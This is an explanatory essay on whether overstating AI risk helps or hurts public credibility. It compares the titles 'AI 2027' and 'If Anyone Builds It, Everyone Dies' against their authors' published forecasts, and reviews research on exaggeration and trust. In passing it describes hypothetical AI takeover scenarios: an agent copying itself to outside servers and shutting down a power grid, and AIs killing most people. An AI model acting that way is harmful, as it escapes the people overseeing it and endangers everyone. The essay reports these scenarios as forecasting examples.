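# Does deliberately strong framing of AI risk build or erode public credibility?

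## What counts as deliberately strong framing

Deliberately strong framing of AI risk means describing the dangers of artificial intelligence in more alarming terms than the speaker's own best estimate supports. These dangers range from lost jobs and criminal misuse to systems more capable than people escaping human control and killing everyone. Defenders of the practice usually expect audiences to believe only part of what they hear, so that a strong claim leaves them with roughly the right amount of concern. Critics answer that it misleads people and weakens trust that the speakers will need later. Much of the recent argument concerns two 2025 titles, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (a scenario of rapid AI progress) and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People disagree about whether either one overstates anything.

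A message can bring the audience's beliefs closer to what the speaker thinks but lose the audience's trust, or keep that trust without bringing their beliefs any closer. These two effects therefore need to be assessed separately.

A headline here is the short claim that most people will see, such as a title, a slogan or a single number. The central estimate is the speaker's best single summary of what they believe, usually a median probability or date. An audience's belief is calibrated when it matches that estimate, even if the estimate is wrong. Forecasters use "calibrated" differently, for a person whose 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time.

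### Most likely year, median and mean

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. The spread is usually skewed toward later dates, because the event can't happen before today but could be delayed for decades. As a result, several honest summaries of the same forecast can differ by years.

Suppose someone asks a forecaster, at the start of 2030, when AI will be able to do any office job as well as a person. Her beliefs follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail, with a median *m* of 8 years and a spread *σ* of 0.8. The most likely value, or mode, is *m* × e^(−σ²), and the mean is *m* × e^(σ²/2).

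| Summary | What it means | Wait from the start of 2030 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | the single most likely year | 8 × 0.53 = 4.2 years | 2034 |
| Median | even odds that it has happened | 8 years | 2038 |
| Mean | the average, weighted by probability | 8 × 1.38 = 11 years | 2041 |

The mode, median and mean all describe the same beliefs. 2034 is the most likely single year, but she gives it only about a 9% chance, and she puts only 28% on AI getting there by the end of that year. The mean falls late because she also sees a one-in-eight chance of waiting more than twenty years. If she makes 2034 her headline, she reports a true statistic that sounds more dramatic than her median because it is four years earlier.

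Institutions with no interest in alarming anyone also have to choose which figure to headline. The Bank of England publishes its inflation forecasts as fan charts, whose coloured bands widen as the forecast reaches further ahead. The Bank's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* gives the central projection as the mode, the single most likely outcome, which produced the milder headline. In *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, Wallis (1999) objected that the mode understated average inflation over a number of years and implied an all-or-nothing view of error, in which only an exactly correct forecast counts.

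Which statistic is most alarming depends on the question. For the date of a feared event it is often the mode, and for the probability of a disaster it is often the mean, because a minority of very worried respondents pulls it up. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers, shows how much the figures can differ. Asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another 661 were asked about the same outcome arising from human inability to control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Losing control is only one route to that outcome, so the second set of answers should if anything be lower, and the wording probably explains part of the gap. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group that ran the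 survey, summarises the results as a median of 5%, with one question at 10%. A campaigner could truthfully print 5%, 10%, 16% or 19%. Quoting means for probabilities and modes for dates is one sign that a speaker is choosing figures because they are alarming.

### Four practices that can produce the same headline

Deliberate overstatement is choosing a headline stronger than one's central estimate in order to affect what the audience believes or does. A forecaster does this if she titles her essay *No Office Jobs After 2032* while putting only 11% on AI reaching that point by the end of 2032, because she expects readers to assume a later date.

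She could instead choose the most alarming true statistic and call the essay *2034: The Most Likely Year*. The title fits her beliefs, but a reader who takes 2034 for her even-odds date will be off by four years. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define paltering as actively using truthful statements to convey a misleading impression, as distinct from making a false statement or passively leaving something out. Cooper, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Behavior*, count true but misleading statements as departures from honesty, though not as lies. Whether the forecaster is paltering depends on her reasons. If she always reports modes and tells readers so, she is following a convention, as the Bank did. If she picked the mode because it was the scariest number she could defend, the definition of deliberate overstatement covers her too.

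One way to frame a worst case strongly is to tell it as a story. For example, an AI safety researcher might write about a company's coding agent that copies itself to outside servers and shuts down a national power grid. He thinks something like this has a 2% chance of happening. He calls the story a scenario in the subtitle, but the title is *The Week the Lights Went Out*. Not every scenario is a worst case, though, and any detailed story is improbable. Ten steps that are each 80% likely given the ones before have only an 11% chance of all happening. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in an interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are likelier to be true, but that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. His group wanted its story to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed, which is a different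 aim from describing the worst that could happen.

The last kind is the sincere strong claim, an alarming claim that matches what the speaker believes, however extreme others find it. For example, a researcher might put the chance of human extinction at 90% if anyone builds AI far more capable than people, and call her book *We Probably Won't Survive This*. Her colleagues may think 90% is absurd, but it is her central estimate, and a reader who believes the title believes roughly what she does.

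These practices differ in how the headline relates to the speaker's private belief, but listeners see only the headline. "AI could end humanity by 2034" might come from someone overstating their view, someone quoting their most likely year, someone promoting a scenario, or someone who means it. To tell which, a reader would need to know the speaker's median and their reasons for choosing that headline, and the reasons are hard to check even when the median is public. News coverage tends to leave out the details that would help. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a new median as if they were the same kind of number, and had implied that it was confident about 2027. The group conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

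Speakers could clear up the confusion by saying that they are overstating, but they have reasons not to. If a speaker announced that she had doubled her numbers, listeners could halve them, and she might as well have given the plain figure. Admitting in general terms that she sometimes overstates can also make people judge her more harshly. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants, comparing communicators who said it is never okay to lie with communicators who said it is sometimes okay. Both kinds then told equivalent lies. Participants often penalised those who had said lying is sometimes okay more than the hypocrites, although few participants believed that lying is always wrong. They took the absolute stance as a sign of future honesty, even after the lie. Communicators, including US government officials, foresaw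 the penalty. These studies concerned lying in general, not exaggeration about risk, but a campaigner who considers publicly defending strategic overstatement faces a similar choice.

Some speakers may also feel that they have nothing to admit. In *Stretching the Truth*, Schweitzer and Hsee (2002) found across four experiments that the values people report are limited by how much room the uncertainty leaves them, because that room affects what they feel able to justify. Forecasts about AI leave a great deal of room. The forecaster with a median of 2038 has an 80% range of 2032 to 2052, and she might name a year near the early end without feeling that she had exaggerated.

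### What studies of credibility measure

Credibility is how competent and honest an audience thinks a speaker is, and so how much weight it gives the speaker's next claim. Relevant studies measure at least four things: belief in the claim, trust in the speaker, trust in the speaker's field, and willingness to act.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, separated belief in a claim from trust in its source. In their first experiment 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, some saw it with a numerical range, and some saw it with a vague remark that it could be somewhat higher or lower. On seven-point scales the vague remark lowered trust in the number by about one point, and trust in the writers of the report by about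 0.4. The numerical range lowered neither significantly. When the team repeated the test with the unemployment figure alone, the vague remark again cost the number some trust but did the source no significant harm.

People can also lose trust in a speaker without losing trust in the speaker's field. In an experiment covered in Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues showed 1,235 Americans statements by a fictional climate scientist. People viewed the scientist more suspiciously only when he took a position on building new nuclear power plants. The team asked separately about trust in the scientific community and support for research funding, and according to a summary from Massey University, advocacy affected neither.

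Action is even further removed. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One that induced negative emotions raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, the largest gain of any intervention. It also appeared to reduce the number of trees participants earned for a planting charity by doing a tedious screening task. The interventions that lowered planting also took the longest, so time pressure may explain part of the drop. Even so, the emotional message would have looked like a success if the study had measured only sharing. The four outcomes can move in opposite directions for AI as well. A frightening headline might win signatures for a petition while making readers trust its author less.

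### The strategy as a chain of premises

As arithmetic the strategy is simple. A speaker who thinks that the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and who expects listeners to credit half of what they hear, announces 20%, and the listeners arrive at 10%. For this to work, four premises have to hold together:

1. Audiences discount, that is, they believe less than the speaker said.
2. The speaker can predict by how much.
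3. Members of the audience are alike enough for one headline to suit them all.
4. Listeners will not notice the practice, or it will not matter if they do.

These premises are the standard for judging the evidence that follows, which includes experiments on exaggeration and the records of health campaigns, climate messaging and failed forecasts.

At least one concrete rule exists for discounting claims about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that those who had been too optimistic about the speed of progress were mostly company leaders. Anyone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. But that rule came from hindsight, and it allows anything from no discount to a threefold one. Todd also found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had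 all expected slower progress than occurred, so a listener who habitually discounted every forecast would have ended up further from the truth.

Errors in predicting the discount matter. If listeners credit four-fifths of the 20% headline, they end up at 16%, and if they credit one-fifth, they end up at 4%. An average can also hide differences between listeners. If half the audience credits nine-tenths of the headline and the other half credits one-tenth, their beliefs will be 18% and 2%. The average is exactly the 10% the speaker wanted them to believe, but no listener believes it.

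Audiences start with very different estimates of AI risk. Before the talk in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median audience member at Harvard put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40–60%, compared with 5% for the researchers in the 2023 survey. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend and the wording differed somewhat, but a headline meant to move the researchers to 10% would be useless for that audience. Vlasceanu and colleagues likewise found that the effects of their climate messages depended on people's prior beliefs and were largely confined to non-sceptics.

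The last premise can fail in several ways. Someone may compare the headline with a median estimate the speaker published elsewhere, a private remark may leak, or the year in the title may pass without the predicted event. The last case is a false alarm, even if the warning was reasonable when the speaker gave it. Listeners who notice can discount the next warning more heavily, so the speaker has to exaggerate more to have the same effect. If listeners divide the stated probability by four, a speaker who believes the risk is 10% must announce 40%. If they divide it by ten, she must announce 100%, and if they discount it further, no headline is strong enough. Speakers with higher estimates reach this limit with less discounting. A speaker who believes the risk is 60% and expects listeners to halve her figure would have to announce 120%.

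## Two disputed titles about AI risk

Critics say both *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claim too much, which makes them natural places to look for deliberate overstatement. Both sets of authors have publicly discussed their titles and their actual estimates, so each title can be compared with what its authors believe.

### How *AI 2027* got its year

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems come close to automating all its programming in early 2027. The systems then speed up their own development and reach superintelligence in December, becoming much better than the best people at every cognitive task. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everybody with a biological weapon. In the other, it slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI, and things turn out well. On the front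 page, Kokotajlo and colleagues called the story their best guess and said they aimed for predictive accuracy.

The team started the first draft in January 2024. At the time, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median estimate of 2027 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the team defines as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Eli Lifland, who wrote that draft, had a median estimate of 2038. The AI Futures Project has published a history of both men's estimates.

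| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (drafting begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The story's date therefore began as the lead author's central estimate. In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his estimate to 2028, partly because of a forecasting argument that Lifland was developing with another researcher, Nikola Jurkovic. The team considered shifting the whole story by a year but decided against it, because the rewrite would have taken a long time and the implications would have stayed the same. Lifland told AXRP that practically everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

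*AI 2027* explained, in a footnote to the sentence that called the story a best guess, that the authors' median forecast was somewhat later and that the story showed something like their mode. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had rewritten the text to make it more engaging, was more open about this. He introduced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

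Many other forecasts at the time also peaked earlier than their median. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, noted that the forecasts on two public prediction sites, Metaculus and Manifold, peaked in or at the very end of 2027 and had a median of 2031. Readers of the copy on the LessWrong forum could also find the remark that, with one possible exception, nobody associated with the scenario seemed to expect things to go as fast as it depicted. People who read more about the project could thus learn that its authors expected later dates. Someone who saw only the title and took 2027 as the median would have been one year off from Kokotajlo's view and four years off from Lifland's.

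The team ran a survey to choose the name. Kokotajlo later looked up his answers and found that he had ranked *What 2027 Looks Like* first, *Crunchtime 2027* second and *What Superintelligence Looks Like* third. His first choice echoed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an unfinished forecast he had published in 2021 that had held up well. Colleagues had also convinced him that the title should be short and include the year. Even the option with no year came with a proposed web address that contained 2027. In hindsight, he thought only his third choice would have been better than the title the team used. In the same discussion, one person objected that the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like, and another doubted that any alternative would have attracted as much attention.

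Attention probably influenced the choice. But nobody in these accounts says the team picked 2027 expecting readers to add a few years, and people with that plan would have had little reason to publish the footnote. Of the practices that can produce a strong headline, this is closest to quoting the most alarming true statistic, though it came about largely through inertia. The team chose a date that the lead author believed and kept it after his view changed.

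### The year becomes the message

About a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and Lifland told AXRP that the reaction was around the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo. The transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), ran with the heading "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

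By November Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and he wrote on X that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied "bro what". Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) included the exchange under a heading that changed 2027 to 2028 and then to 2030. Its writers thought the title had clearly suggested that AGI would exist by 2027 if trends continued. They also quoted White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who wrote late in the year that "timelines keep expanding". Krishnan was describing a general trend, and many forecasters, including this team, had indeed moved their dates back.

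Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing sceptic about AI companies' claims, treated the change as a concession. He wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that it probably would not come this decade. He also repeated an older complaint that such scenarios are "practically marketing materials" for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise huge sums if investors think AGI is imminent. On Marcus's view, a frightening forecast of rapid progress helps the companies even if the forecasters are honest and every reader understands their median correctly.

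On 22 November 2025, AI 2027 moved its explanation from a footnote to the main text of its front page, which now said that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year and that their medians were somewhat longer. This didn't settle the matter. The team released a new forecasting model at the end of December, and in January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project's list of press errors includes confusing modes with medians and attributing Lifland's results to Kokotajlo. The new model's website opened on Lifland's settings, which gave later dates, and four outlets reported the results as Kokotajlo's. The team then changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since AI 2027 was published, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

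One newspaper report shows that qualifying a forecast can have little effect once the year is in the title. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* noted that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. It still presented the new forecast for autonomous coding, the early 2030s, as a retreat from 2027, as though one date had simply replaced the other.

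In his AXRP interview, Lifland said he thought the name had helped make people focus on the date, more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed when 2027 turned out not to be the median. The interview was released in August 2026 but must have been recorded months earlier, since he still gave Kokotajlo's median as about 2030. He also thought many people had "made updates in the right direction", towards believing that it could happen quickly. He was disappointed that so few people had written good alternative scenarios, since prompting them had been one of the aims.

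Lifland was judging his own project and cited no survey of readers. By his account, though, the message improved some people's beliefs and irritated others, who may now give the authors less credit. The emphasis on the date also drew expert critics to the weakest part of the work. A team member estimated that the timelines model had taken about 5% as much effort as the scenario, but the model attracted the most detailed criticism. Lifland accepted some of the faults that the blogger titotal found in it.

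### "2027 after all"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, most directly accused the title *AI 2027* of damaging credibility. In the comments on his forum post of 20 December, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), he wrote that the title was "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet" in exchange for short-term gains. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have picked another name if Yudkowsky had complained before the launch.

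Another commenter thought the exact year hardly mattered. If, by the end of 2027, nobody still expected AI to remain a normal technology, no one would hold the title against the authors. If people did still expect that, calling the scenario *AI 2029* would not have helped.

During 2026 the forecasts reversed direction and moved earlier. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in the scenario's first year was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecast dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines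 Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines slightly again.

The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human ones. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. In the update, the group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

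Their main evidence was an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Chinese news site Phoenix summarised it in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026; roughly, "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune"). METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined benchmark score, and guessed that AI itself now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, and that this acceleration had come five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* story. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026.

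The charge that the title *AI 2027* would damage its authors' credibility now looks weaker than it did a year earlier. Marcus declared the scenario postponed, but its authors now expect one of its central events in 2027, which is no longer just the most likely year for it. If they are right, people who remember the title will see it as a warning that came true and the mockery of late 2025 as a mistake.

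The authors now stand to lose more credibility if they are wrong, because their November post puts the year in a second headline with its subtitle, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In 2025 they could reply to critics that 2027 had only ever been their mode, the single most likely year. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, that reply won't cover the second headline, which states what they think will probably happen. The forecast also makes an exception for a deliberate slowdown, which the authors themselves are urging. A slowdown could make the forecast inapplicable without making it false, but a reader who remembered only the title would see another failed prophecy.

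The reversals may also have damaged credibility, since the press reported the forecasters as changing their minds in both January and November. Forecasters should revise their numbers when evidence arrives, but a title can't be revised in the same way, and each new forecast invites comparison with the title.

### A title that its authors mean

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book's full claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone will die. In 2017, Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030.

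The title set off a long argument on LessWrong, where most participants already worried about AI. Forum member Raemon defended it in *The title is reasonable* (2025). Raemon thought people were reacting to how confident the authors sounded and had not worked out what the title claimed. The claim is about what would happen with present understanding and techniques, so expecting our understanding of AI to improve dramatically, or a quite different kind of AI to replace today's, does not contradict it. Raemon wanted critics to name the step in the argument that they rejected.

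Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that he disagreed with both the title and the thesis. He thought the authors were behaving reasonably given what they believed, and he did not call them dishonest. He also thought the book was probably good on balance, although he had not yet finished it. He objected that they seemed to be defending a probability of death above 98%, when a claim of more than 20% would be far easier to defend and would justify many of the same actions. He expected thoughtful readers to reject the stronger claim, and thought they would have good reason to.

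The claim that the risk is above 98% is much harder to support than the claim that it is above 20%, because it requires all the possible ways of surviving to total less than 2%. A reader who can think of three separate reasons for hope, and gives each a 1% chance of working out, must already reject it. The same reader could add reasons for hope until they totaled almost 80% and still accept the 20% claim. Raemon thought that Nanda was reducing a detailed argument to a number. Nanda replied that no single step was his true objection. He thought many of the steps could be right or wrong, and he did not think anyone could reach 98% on such a complex question with so little data.

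If Yudkowsky and Soares do believe something like 98%, "more than 20%" would also be a true statement of their view, but it would leave readers who believed it with a much lower estimate than theirs. Nanda was in effect recommending that they understate their belief in the headline because a weaker claim would be easier to defend.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, said Raemon's defence ran two claims together. He called it a "motte and bailey", which means defending a modest claim when challenged and then going back to a bolder one. The modest claim is that if people built superintelligence directly, with something like today's methods and no better understanding, they would all die. The bolder one is that on the current trajectory everyone will die if superintelligence arrives without a miracle or a long pause (say, more than 15 years). Greenblatt thought the authors clearly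 intended something broad. He expected that, by default, companies would be able to use huge amounts of work from less capable AIs before anyone built superintelligence, so both the methods and the understanding would be different by then.

Raemon conceded that the phrasing had been somewhat like that and edited the post, but argued that "anything like current techniques" sets a high bar, which ordinary progress at present rates would not clear. Greenblatt thought that a million AIs somewhat smarter than people, each putting the equivalent of 100 years into the problem, would clear it. A user called habryka doubted that anyone could get so much work out of AIs without slowing down first. Greenblatt then reconsidered the question with a fiftieth of that labour. He still disagreed, but said he expected to end up thinking the risk was higher than he had before.

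People also disputed the word "everyone". Greenblatt put the chance that an AI takeover would kill literally every human at perhaps 30%. He thought a takeover would kill most people in expectation and be terrible regardless, but the chance of survivors made him unwilling to say "everyone dies". Raemon agreed that this was a fair reason to reject the literal title. Soares, who elsewhere urges people worried about AI to say so bluntly, answered that he thought survival less likely than Greenblatt did and counted more outcomes as death. His examples included an AI that kept creatures related to us as dogs are to wolves, and one that sold digital backups of humanity to aliens. He expected most people to find such exceptions confusing, and a book title has no room for them.

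Soares's answer is the closest thing in the dispute to an admission that the title goes beyond what he literally believes. The gap is small, and most of it disappears given what he counts as death. He cited brevity and clarity as his reasons and did not mention readers discounting the claim.

The title also caused difficulty for the book's supporters. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, said it was hard to endorse the book without also affirming the claim on its cover. Supporters who did not believe the claim had to add a caveat or seem to agree with it. He preferred to shorten the name to *IABI*, which leaves out the last two words. He thought it was appropriate to make sensational claims if you believe them, as he said Yudkowsky does, but not to make them because they are sensational.

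Less friendly critics judged the book's contents against its title. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that with such a title, one would expect the book to be full of evidence for its claim. Their complaint is close to the opposite of the one about *AI 2027*, whose title gives critics a date on which they can declare it wrong. Because the book's title has no year, critics can object instead that no date would ever count against it.

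The computer scientist Scott Aaronson came closest to suggesting that the book could persuade readers who discounted its claims. In his blog review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that even someone who agreed with "only a quarter" of the book would probably finish it convinced that governments needed to be more cautious. He was predicting how readers would respond, and did not suggest that the authors had asked for four times what they wanted. Agreeing with a quarter of the book also differs from thinking its conclusion is a quarter as likely as it claims, since a reader might accept only the chapters that matter least to that conclusion, or only the most important ones.

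Neither title is a documented case of exaggeration intended to leave the audience with an accurate estimate. The headline date of *AI 2027* was earlier than its authors' median forecasts, but they said so in a note published with it. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a title very close to what they believe.

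## The case for a headline stronger than the estimate

Few people defend deliberate overstatement under their own names, and critics often misread remarks as confessions of it. Al Gore once spoke of an "over-representation of factual presentations" on the dangers of climate change, but his interviewer later explained on the news site Grist that they had been discussing how much of the film *An Inconvenient Truth* covered the science and how much covered solutions. Critics also often quote the climate scientist Stephen Schneider on the "double ethical bind" between being honest and being effective. In AI safety, people defend overstatement mostly in forum comments, without a well-known name attached. The nearest signed defences come from a philosopher of science and from two economists who study climate treaties.

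### Correcting for disbelief

One argument is that a speaker owes listeners true beliefs, not just true sentences. If listeners halve whatever they hear, a researcher who honestly reports a 10% risk leaves them believing it is 5%. If she knew they would do this, she knowingly left them with a false belief, and a defender of stronger headlines could even accuse her of paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Had she said 20%, her statement would have been false, but listeners would have arrived at her actual estimate of 10%.

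The philosopher Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, removes one objection to a headline stronger than the estimate. Using the case of climate science, he argues that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. They might still have to be honest in most cases for some further reason, such as keeping the public's trust, so he isn't recommending exaggeration. In *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, Kelsall calls John an epistemic paternalist and rejects his position. On Kelsall's account, John would permit lying to sustain public trust in scientific authority. Even on those terms, a speaker who overstates AI risk would need to show that doing so sustains trust rather than erodes it.

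The researcher who says 10% is not paltering, because paltering requires an intention to mislead and she has none. She can also address the disbelief. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), Nate Soares suggests asking dismissive listeners what they know that the Nobel laureates, laboratory heads and highly cited researchers who share the concern do not. If people discount a warning because they think it is a fringe view, telling them who else holds it addresses the cause without changing the number.

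The argument also assumes that the speaker knows which way listeners err, and a version common on AI forums suggests that she may not. In that version, the public can't take in "probably" and will hear either that AGI is near or that it isn't, so if there is a real chance that it is near, campaigners should say that it is. But people who hear "there's a good chance AGI is near" as "AGI is near" end up more worried than the speaker, and correcting for that would take a weaker headline. The same person might halve a percentage and ignore a "probably", so even a reliable measure of how much people discount numbers would not tell a speaker how to word a title.

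One forum participant suggested "We don't know if AGI is near, but it could be" as a message short enough for anyone. Someone replied that people would remember only the first half. "AGI could be near" avoids that problem and is still true.

### Getting noticed

Proponents argue that most people never read past a title, so an exact but dull one leaves public understanding unchanged. A stronger title brings readers in, and the text can then give them the full picture. The large early readership of *AI 2027* lends this some support.

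Many press officers seem to make the same assumption. Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared British universities' press releases with the papers behind them. They counted a release as exaggerated if it gave stronger advice than the paper, turned a correlation into a cause, or applied findings from animals to people. Releases with exaggerated advice led to at least one news story 59% of the time, against 52% for releases without it. The gap was also seven points for causal claims and for animal studies. None of these differences was statistically significant.

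The team's later study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), examined 534 press releases from scientific journals. Exaggerated advice received less coverage than plain advice (34% against 53%). Exaggerated causal claims received more coverage than plain ones (66% against 49%), though that gap could have been due to chance. In the combined set of 996 releases, caveats did not significantly reduce coverage.

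*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019), a replication, again found small, non-significant advantages for exaggeration. It also cites a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. These results are consistent with a modest gain in coverage. But they are all correlational, so they don't show how a plain version of the same release would have done, and the exaggerations were far milder than a claim that everyone will die.

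The hope that the text will correct the title looks weaker. In the journal sample, 80% of news stories overstated the causal claim when the press release had, compared with 26% when it hadn't, so journalists mostly repeated the exaggeration. The argument also undermines itself, because the fewer people read past a title, the fewer will find an explanation inside, such as the footnote in *AI 2027*.

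Strong wording also explains little about which AI warnings spread. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares several people who left AI companies over safety. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post had roughly a million views after two days. Jacob Coxon resigned from the same company in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post passed 100 million views within days, although his language was no more alarming than Sharma's. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to timing. Opinion polls had turned against data centres in the first months of the year, and by September 64% of respondents in one survey opposed building them rapidly. He adds that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

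Seeking attention may also reduce support. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* cites earlier research that found extreme tactics, including inflammatory rhetoric, are good at winning publicity. Its own three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, found that such tactics lowered support for the cause because people identified less with the movement.

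### Hedged language and urgent politics

Some people go further and say that hedged language can't produce urgent political action at all. One participant in a forum debate about whether AI safety advocates had cried wolf made this argument. The participant thought that technical people might punish overconfidence, but that the general public and policymakers, the audiences that now mattered, would not. This participant put the chance of doom at about 90%, so blunt wording would have been sincere. Someone who believed 10% could use the same reasoning to justify sounding certain.

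Coxon's resignation was a rough test. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and said his own estimate of the odds of extinction within a decade was above 10%. He also said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, who had earlier argued that regulation would put the United States behind China, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" development. Lichtenberg judged the response more immediate and bipartisan than any that followed the earlier warnings.

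Coxon's words were blunt, so the episode isn't evidence that careful language alone moves politicians. But they evidently treated the matter as urgent even though Hubinger gave "greater than 10%" as a personal estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had given odds of 10% to 20% after leaving Google in 2023 without prompting a similar response, which fits Lichtenberg's view that the timing made the difference.

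Technical audiences are also less separate from political ones than the forum argument requires. Politicians take advice from people who follow the field. When AI forecasters moved their dates back, a White House adviser and general newspapers noticed as well as specialists. The readers whom van der Bles and colleagues tested did not trust a report's writers significantly less when its figure came with a numerical range. Speakers may therefore lose little trust by hedging with numbers, and if so, they have less to gain from dropping the hedge.

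A stronger claim might also fail to mobilise people for reasons unrelated to hedging. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that communication centred on existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. They attributed this to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor intuitions about exponential growth, and the lack of connection between extinction stories and their own lives. Raising the probability in the title would not fix any of these problems. They wrote ten months before Coxon's post, but a burst of political statements does not yet amount to sustained mobilisation.

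### When too little concern costs more than too much

The argument for speakers leaning towards alarm is that the two possible errors are so unequal. Worrying too much about AI may waste money and delay useful products, but if people worry too little about something that kills everyone, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

The premise is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *p*. The precaution is worth taking when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. If the loss is 50 times the cost, the threshold is 2%. A researcher who puts the probability at 10% is already at five times the threshold, and she can say so. Announcing 20% adds nothing for a listener who accepts the comparison.

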